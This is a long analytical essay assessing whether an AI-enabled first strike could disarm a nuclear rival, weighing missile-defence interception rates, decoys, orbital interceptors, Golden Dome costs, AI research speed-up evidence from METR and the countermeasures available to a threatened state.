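| Drones | about 170 | All failed or were shot down before reaching Israeli airspace |
| Cruise missiles | about 30 | All failed or were intercepted |
| Ballistic missiles | about 120 | About 60 failed, about 10 hit their targets, and perhaps 10 more landed wide |

More than half of the "missiles" were slow drones that fighter aircraft could chase, so shooting them down is not evidence about whether ballistic missiles can be stopped. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, which left about 60 for Israel and its allies to face. By the study's estimate, they intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of these. Ten hits out of 320 give a success rate of 97 per cent, not 99, even if every failure counts as an interception.

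The effectiveness of missile defence makes a large difference to the preemption claim. Suppose a first strike destroyed 99 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads, leaving about 18. A defence that intercepted 99 per cent of incoming warheads would probably stop them all, but one that intercepted 60 to 80 per cent would let through four to seven.

The defenders also had advantages that they would lack in a nuclear war. Iran gave advance warning, and Israel had help from the United States, France, Britain and Jordan. The Iranian missiles travelled about 1,000 km at about 3 km a second. An intercontinental missile travels ten times as far, and its warhead moves at more than 7 km a second. The warhead also spends most of its flight in space, where light decoys work.

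Iran has attacked again since. A photograph published with Novelly's *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) shows a rocket half-buried outside Jericho after Iranian and Houthi attacks in June 2026, but one fallen rocket is not enough to tell how many the defences stopped. Even a better interception rate against Iran would not transfer easily to Russia or China. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israeli and American successes against Iranian ballistic missiles are no evidence that a shield over the United States would work.

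### Several interceptors for each warhead

Aschenbrenner could reply that the attacker should fire more interceptors. If the attacker fires *k* interceptors at a warhead, and each independently hits with probability *s*, the warhead gets through with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*.

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that are designed to stop intercontinental missiles. They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, which suggests an *s* of 55 per cent. The table uses that figure, and its last column adds a 5 per cent chance that a shared problem makes every interceptor miss.

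| Interceptors per warhead | Warhead gets through if failures are independent | With a 5% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 1,000 | effectively never | 5% |

If failures are independent, as in the middle column, mass production could solve missile defence. Ten mediocre interceptors give almost perfect protection, and Aschenbrenner's thousands per missile are far more than anyone needs. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure, and extra interceptors stop helping after the first ten or so. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, but any risk of shared failure sets a minimum chance that a warhead gets through, however many interceptors are built. A shared failure would affect the defence against every warhead, so if 90 were incoming, the attacker would face a 5 per cent chance that all 90 landed.

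A missile attack on Riyadh in November 2017 suggests that interceptors do sometimes fail for a shared reason. A Saudi battery of American-made Patriot interceptors fired five times at one Houthi missile, and the warhead still exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had had an independent 80 per cent chance of a hit, all five would have missed about once in 3,000 attempts. Either the chance of a hit was very low, or the five misses had a common cause. This is only one case, though, and people remember it because the defence failed.

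The American Physical Society warns that extra interceptors don't help if they share a design flaw or can't pick out the warhead. Under current practice, the United States would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so 44 interceptors could deal with at most 11 objects. The 55 per cent success rate in tests is probably too generous. The testers chose the launch times, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

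### Decoys

Decoys are the best-known reason interceptors fail together. Once a missile's engines stop, its warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow them, a metal-coated balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The missile can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one. If ground sensors pick the wrong balloon, every interceptor they guide will go after it.

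The defence could fire at every object, including the decoys. Suppose a missile releases six warheads, each with 20 convincing decoy balloons, making 126 objects. With 1,000 interceptors for that missile, the defence could fire about eight at each object. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, each warhead would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through. Mass production by Aschenbrenner's robot factories would therefore help the defence. But with 200 balloons per warhead, there would be more objects than interceptors, and balloons are much easier to make.

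The attacker's AI could help tell a balloon containing a warhead from empty ones, perhaps by detecting a tiny difference in how it cools or wobbles. But if the balloons all look alike, the data may not contain a difference for the AI or any other analyst to find. Better sensors could also observe the objects from closer range. Today's interceptors can distinguish them as separate points only about a minute before impact, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

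The retaliating state could also disrupt the sensors. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, which would block or bend radar signals. In 1963, US Defense Department researchers found that much smaller and thinner clouds caused average errors of 4 km in one common type of radar. An interceptor has to hit an object about a metre long. Higher-frequency radars would be less affected, but the cloud would still make it harder to identify the warhead.

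Mass-producing interceptors might help most at the end of a warhead's flight. In about the last ten seconds, the atmosphere strips away the light decoys, so defenders can tell what to shoot at. But only interceptors based very near the target can reach the warhead in time, so each battery can protect at most one city or military base. A state with robot factories could perhaps give every city a battery. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere could still blind the batteries' sensors, and the rival could concentrate its surviving warheads on a few places.

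The physicists judge that American defences against even North Korea's intercontinental missiles have low capability, and that this will probably still be true in 15 years. They examined attacks by one missile or ten, and left out Russia and China because defending against them would be much harder. The United States has spent over $400 billion on missile defence since 1957. The forecast covers systems that human engineers are building and proposing, so it doesn't establish what superintelligence might design, but it does show that current defences are far from "impenetrable".

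### Interceptors in orbit

The defence can avoid most of the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The engines of current intercontinental missiles burn for three to five minutes. Interceptors on the ground are usually too far away to reach the missile in that time, so Golden Dome's planners want to put interceptors on satellites. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, and most of them are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off.

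Stein and colleagues adapt a formula from 1990 to estimate how many satellites this requires. In simplified form, the number needed for one interceptor to reach each of *n* missiles is about

*N* = *n* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*r* + *vt*)²

Here *R* is the earth's radius, *L* is the northernmost latitude to cover, *r* is the radius of the launch area, *v* is the interceptor's speed, and *t* is the time available for its flight. That time is the missile's burn time minus the time the defence takes to notice the launch and release an interceptor.

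The formula gives about 27,000 satellites for the 110 silos at Hami, or about 250 per missile, assuming that the missiles burn for 190 seconds, the release time is 30 seconds and the interceptors travel at 4 km a second. If China built missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, the total would rise to about 130,000. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that such a missile would need to be only 5 per cent heavier.

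Superintelligence might cut the release time to 15 seconds by automating the decision, though Stein and colleagues warn that nobody would then have time to check whether the rocket was carrying a warhead or a weather instrument. It could also make interceptors faster, which would help more because the number of satellites needed falls roughly with the square of interceptor speed. But faster interceptors need far more fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that an interceptor reaching 9.9 km a second would weigh nearly 20 tonnes.

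The number of satellites needed also depends on how many missiles are left to intercept, so the attacker gains a great deal by striking first. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of the Hami missiles, five or six would remain, and about 1,500 satellites could cover them.

Submarines make interception even harder. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, an article in War on the Rocks, estimates that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on costs, has priced a national defence system with 7,800 interceptors in space. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, these could engage only ten missiles at once. If one submarine survived and fired all 16 missiles at once, six of them, with about 38 warheads, would get past the space-based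 interceptors, and the rest of the system would have to stop them.

### What Golden Dome would cost

CBO estimated in May 2026 that the whole Golden Dome system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about $720 billion of this, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Each $22 million satellite would last five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year.

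The 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale proposes would cost $2.2 trillion to build at $22 million each. If AI made them ten times cheaper, as he predicts, they would cost $220 billion, plus about $44 billion a year for replacements, which a rich state could afford. At CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, the interceptors could engage about 128 missiles at once, several times more than Russia would have left after a 95 per cent effective strike. On cost and numbers alone, his scheme is not absurd, but it would work only if the cheap satellites performed as well as the expensive ones and the rival kept its slow-burning missiles.

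The existing programme is far smaller. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and first put the cost at $175 billion. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) notes that CBO priced "one illustrative approach", not the administration's own plan. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, now estimates $185 billion through 2035. He told Congress that outside groups reach their large estimates by multiplying the cost of old systems, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). His objection is fair in principle, but his plan may also provide much less protection.

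Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects and upgrades equipment that the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Congress had provided about $23 billion by April 2026, and in August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority.

The orbiting interceptors are still prototypes. The Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies in April 2026 and has since dropped several of them, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which cites Bloomberg. Guetlein has said he will abandon the interceptors if they prove too expensive.

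A rival could attack such a constellation instead of building enough missiles to overwhelm it. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched missiles could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at a fortieth of the satellites' cost. AI might change that ratio, but the satellites would still follow predictable orbits that regularly pass over the rival's territory. Russia has given at least five of its mobile-missile divisions a laser that can dazzle satellites, and US officials believe it is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. A single nuclear explosion there could immediately disable satellites within sight of it and damage many others through radiation, opening gaps for the surviving missiles.

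## Whether a lead would last long enough to build and use such a force

A state would need years to build the sensors, drones and interceptors, and its rivals would use that time to catch up in AI and protect their weapons. The leading state would therefore have to finish its force, and use it or threaten to, before its lead ran out.

### Lead multiplied by speed

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, so superintelligence would make weapons research at least ten times faster. His argument relies on multiplying this speedup by the length of the lead, though he never writes out the calculation. If a state gets superintelligence *L* years before its rival and its research then runs *s* times as fast, it makes *sL* years' worth of progress before the rival gets superintelligence. The rival's human researchers make *L* years' worth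 in that time, so the gap between the two states grows by *L*(*s* − 1) years.

At ten times the old speed, a two-year lead adds 18 years, slightly less than the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq in 1991 by Aschenbrenner's figures. A four-month lead adds three years.

| Lead | Gap added at ten times the speed | Speed-up needed to add 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 61 times |
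| 7 months | about 5 years | 35 times |
| 1 year | 9 years | 21 times |
| 2 years | 18 years | 11 times |
| 3 years | 27 years | 8 times |

The value of a lead depends heavily on the speed-up. If superintelligence fitted a century of progress into five years, a two-year lead would give the leader 40 years' worth of progress, 38 more than at the ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner's only support for a tenfold speed-up in weapons research is his comparison to the 20th century.

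He argues much more carefully for a tenfold speed-up of AI research itself, in the second chapter of "Situational Awareness". He thinks automation could increase research effort about a millionfold. But the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, so he expects them to speed up research only about tenfold. They would do this by choosing experiments better, avoiding bugs and testing ideas on small models first.

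Aschenbrenner expects AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over because people can do it entirely on computers, and he contrasts it with biology, which may need laboratory work. Weapons research is more like biology, because it requires testing sensors at sea and firing interceptors at targets. He expects superintelligences to do as much as possible in simulation, and robots to do the rest at ten times human speed. Simulation would help a lot with aerodynamics and electronics, but less with a rival's secret equipment, because it can only include what its designers know.

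The six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner wants to allow for would cut a two-year lead to 18 months. At ten times the normal speed, those 18 months would yield 15 years of progress, 13.5 more than at the normal speed.

### Building the force

After research produces a design, the state must still test, manufacture and deploy it. Current programmes are slow at all of this. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would take three years, a figure that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous, and the programme's second stage is not due until 2035. Navies need most of a decade to build a missile submarine, so neither side could do much to renew its fleet during a two-year lead.

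SpaceX has launched satellites faster than anyone else. It began launching its Starlink internet satellites in 2019 and took more than six years to reach 10,000. At that average pace, launching the 100,000 orbiting interceptors that Pimpale proposes would take over 60 years. At ten times the pace it would take about six years, and if each interceptor lasted five years, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes, the first ones would wear out before the last were launched.

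Aschenbrenner argues that robots would build factories, which would build more robots. His estimates of how fast production would grow range from 30 per cent a year to several doublings a year. Over two years, production would rise by 69 per cent at the low end of that range, but sixteenfold at two doublings a year.

Even the faster growth would take a while to produce the number of interceptors described in "Situational Awareness". Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. If output started at that rate and doubled every six months, the company would need about five years to make half a million, or roughly a thousand for each Russian missile. A government could start from a much higher rate by converting car and aircraft factories, as the United States did in the Second World War. But an interceptor that can stop an intercontinental missile is harder to build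 than a Patriot.

The rival also needs time to respond, so these delays don't guarantee its safety. Suppose the leading state takes *A* years after getting superintelligence to finish its force. The rival gets superintelligence *L* years after the leading state and then takes *C* years to field an effective defence. The leading state then has a window of *L* + *C* − *A* years to act. With a two-year lead, a three-year build and a rival that needs one year, the window is zero. If robot factories cut the build to one year, the window is two years. With a five-month lead, a three-year build and a rival that still needs one year, the rival would be ready about a year and a half before the leading state.

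The rival might not wait for superintelligence either. If its satellites spotted the construction after a year, it could start building tunnels and decoys at once. These might or might not be good enough, but the rival would have a chance to find out before the attack.

### AI progress up to late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI progress have held up well so far. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026. For example, he foresaw models that think for longer before answering, and OpenAI released one about four months later. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of his main predictions and rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

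On his slower schedule, AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

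The main measurement is Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7, which is within Aschenbrenner's range for this stage.

This evidence supports his timetable but has some large gaps. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's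 conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public a few months earlier, in August 2026, when it acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described a larger speed-up than that, above twofold, as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

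Individual Anthropic employees report far larger gains than the company as a whole has made. Staff with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Earlier in 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate of four times for a previous model, and the company's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that Anthropic considers both the fourfold and eightfold figures too high.

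If even part of the twelvefold gain is real, most of it is lost before the model is finished, presumably because people still have to wait for experiments and training runs. A weapons programme would involve more of this waiting, so making its designers ten times as productive could speed up the arrival of weapons by much less than tenfold.

### Tasks that are hard to check

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR originally found that this doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's January 2026 revision confirmed a much faster trend since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

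Equal jumps on this scale aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes recent progress more impressive than early progress, but it also makes it risky to extend the trend line to tasks that take years.

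*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Coding gains continued, but the models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a disarming strike would involve a lot of judgement with little feedback, because nobody could test the attack first.

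In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than leading forecasts implied. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's. Progress may be uneven between companies, or benchmark scores may rise faster than useful work does.

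The more important stages of Aschenbrenner's schedule are still to come. He expects AI to at least triple the speed of research in 2027/28 and increase it tenfold in 2028/29. OpenAI's own target of an AI researcher by March 2028 is close to the first date. The evidence up to late 2026 makes these dates hard to dismiss, but it all concerns AI research, not how fast AI could develop weapons.

### The government project that has not formed

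Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse. In "Situational Awareness" he predicts that the leading AI companies will "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, that Congress will provide trillions of dollars, and that the core researchers will move to a secure site. He expects this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Dubach found that none of it had happened by May 2026. The closest step was the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that used the language of the Manhattan Project but only directed national laboratories to use AI in science. The deadline has not passed, and there is some pressure for a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls for the government to help secure AI research.

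The preemption claim doesn't require a merger, since a government could buy the technology from a company. But Aschenbrenner relies on the project to keep the research secret and direct it towards defence. Starting late would also shorten the lead. By his own account, the American atomic bomb effort started slowly after Einstein's letter of 1939 and reached full scale only in December 1941. A similar delay after superintelligence arrived would use up a two-year lead.

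The US government has also made it easier for China to compete. Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten controls on chip exports as it realised what was at stake. Dubach reports that the government instead scrapped a major set of restrictions in May 2025 and announced in December that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China.

### How far behind China is

Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to fall behind and secret algorithms to give the United States a lasting lead. This is the only prediction rated "wrong" in the scorecard. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were about three to six months behind the leading American ones. Pimpale estimates the American lead at about seven months.

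If weapons development ran ten times faster, a lead of three to six months would add about two to four and a half years of weapons technology. That is far less than the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which was not enough for it to find Iraq's mobile launchers. If the lead stays this short, the preemption claim depends on hacking or on a speed-up much larger than tenfold.

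However, the gap between public models may be a poor guide to the lead that matters, because companies don't release everything they have. METR's assessment covered three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when these models are included. If an American company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a public gap of five months means an actual lead of eight, minus however far Chinese companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones.

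The gap could also widen if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Chinese developers have allegedly trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, known as distillation, and secrecy would make that harder. According to the scorecard, security measures would do no more than buy time if rivals can reproduce a model within months. That is a serious weakness for most purposes, but it matters less to an attacker who needs time to build and use such a force.

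Computing power would matter more during an intelligence explosion because it would determine how many automated researchers each side could run. A country that reached AGI five months late with a fifth of the computers might fall further behind. Even if the delay stayed at five months, with AI progressing ten times as fast as today, it would equal about four years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner's case for "mere months" depends on this effect.

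Other things could shrink the lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, in which case China might get the crucial methods within weeks. Dubach thinks China has caught up mainly through published research and reverse engineering, which better lab security would not stop. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading companies to slow down. If only American companies did so, their lead would shrink.

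This evidence gives little support for a dependable lead of two years. The lead seems most likely to start at several months, and nobody has measured how it would change once AI did most of the research.

### What a threatened state could do in the meantime

A government that feared for its deterrent could protect it in several ways. The table's warhead-loading times are Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for Russia, and the other entries are rough judgements.

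| Countermeasure | Time needed | Cost | Added risk of accident or unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load stored warheads onto existing forces | Hours or days for bombers, months for submarines, years for land-based missiles | Low | Some, because more weapons leave storage |
| Build more warheads and missiles | Years | High | Fairly small |
| Disperse launchers and submarines | Hours to weeks | Moderate, but hard to sustain | Moderate, because it looks like preparation for an attack |
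| Delegate authority to launch | Days to months | Very low | High |
| Set up automatic retaliation | Months to years | Moderate | Very high |
| Deliver weapons without ballistic missiles | Years | High | High for nuclear-powered weapons |

Against a very capable attacker, better hiding places would help a country more than a much larger arsenal, though building more warheads is the most obvious response. Suppose an attacker finds 99 per cent of China's 620 warheads, disables 99 per cent of those it finds, and intercepts 99 per cent of what China then fires. If every warhead is on a missile, an average of 0.12 warheads would land. With 1,000 warheads, the average would be 0.2. If China instead kept its 620 warheads but hid them well enough that the attacker found only 90 per cent, it would be almost 0.7.

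China is doing some of both. Its stockpile grew by only about 20 warheads in 2025, and at that pace it would take 19 years to reach 1,000. The US Defense Department has projected that China will reach that number by 2030, which would require adding about 95 a year. China could move faster by loading warheads it already has, since it has far more launchers than deployed warheads. But its submarines and mobile launchers would then carry live weapons in peacetime, and its leaders would give up some of the central control they value.

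Dispersal works quickly and counters the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale considers most feasible. But crews tire and vehicles break down, so a state can't easily keep it up for years. It also alarms the other side, which can't tell whether launchers leaving their garrisons are being hidden or prepared to fire.

Delegating launch authority takes little money and would make both decapitation and hacking less effective. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might do it if it thought drones could assassinate everyone able to order retaliation. The danger grows with the number of people who have the authority. If 50 commanders could each launch without permission, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so wrongly each year, there would be a wrongful launch about once every 20 years. Stricter screening that cut the chance to one in 10,000 would reduce this to about once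 every 200 years, which is still alarming for an event that could start a nuclear war.

A state could take commanders out of the launch decision with a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically after an attack. Goldstein and Salib describe a version that launches unless it receives a coded cancellation at regular intervals. An attacker who cut communications would trigger a launch, but so would a broken transmitter. Russia's existing system is semi-automatic, so people still have to take part. Neither version would help much if drones had already sabotaged the missiles.

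Missile defence would be less useful against weapons that don't arrive on missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions torpedoes aimed at coasts, stealth bombers, and bombs smuggled into the enemy's country beforehand. In March 2018, Russian President Putin announced Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In August 2019, an explosion that US officials linked to Burevestnik killed at least five people. Putin announced successful tests of both weapons in October 2025, so even a state with long experience took more than seven years to get from announcing them to reporting successful tests.

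China has put more effort into getting missiles past defences. US officials say that in 2021 it tested a weapon that flew most of the way round the world before gliding to its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, away from the radars that watch the northern routes.

The most desperate option does not require delivering weapons to a target. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weak state that hides a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threatens to detonate it there. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that would also harm the attacker. Interceptors could not stop this. However, an attacker could still find the stockpile, and many people would doubt that any government would carry out the threat.

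A state's choice among these would depend largely on how much warning it had. With several years, it could dig tunnels, build decoys and expand its forces without loosening control over them. If it expected a rival to gain an advantage within months, it would have time only to load warheads, disperse its forces and delegate launch authority. A cyberattack would leave even less time, so a state that feared one would have to delegate or automate its retaliation before it knew whether the threat was real.
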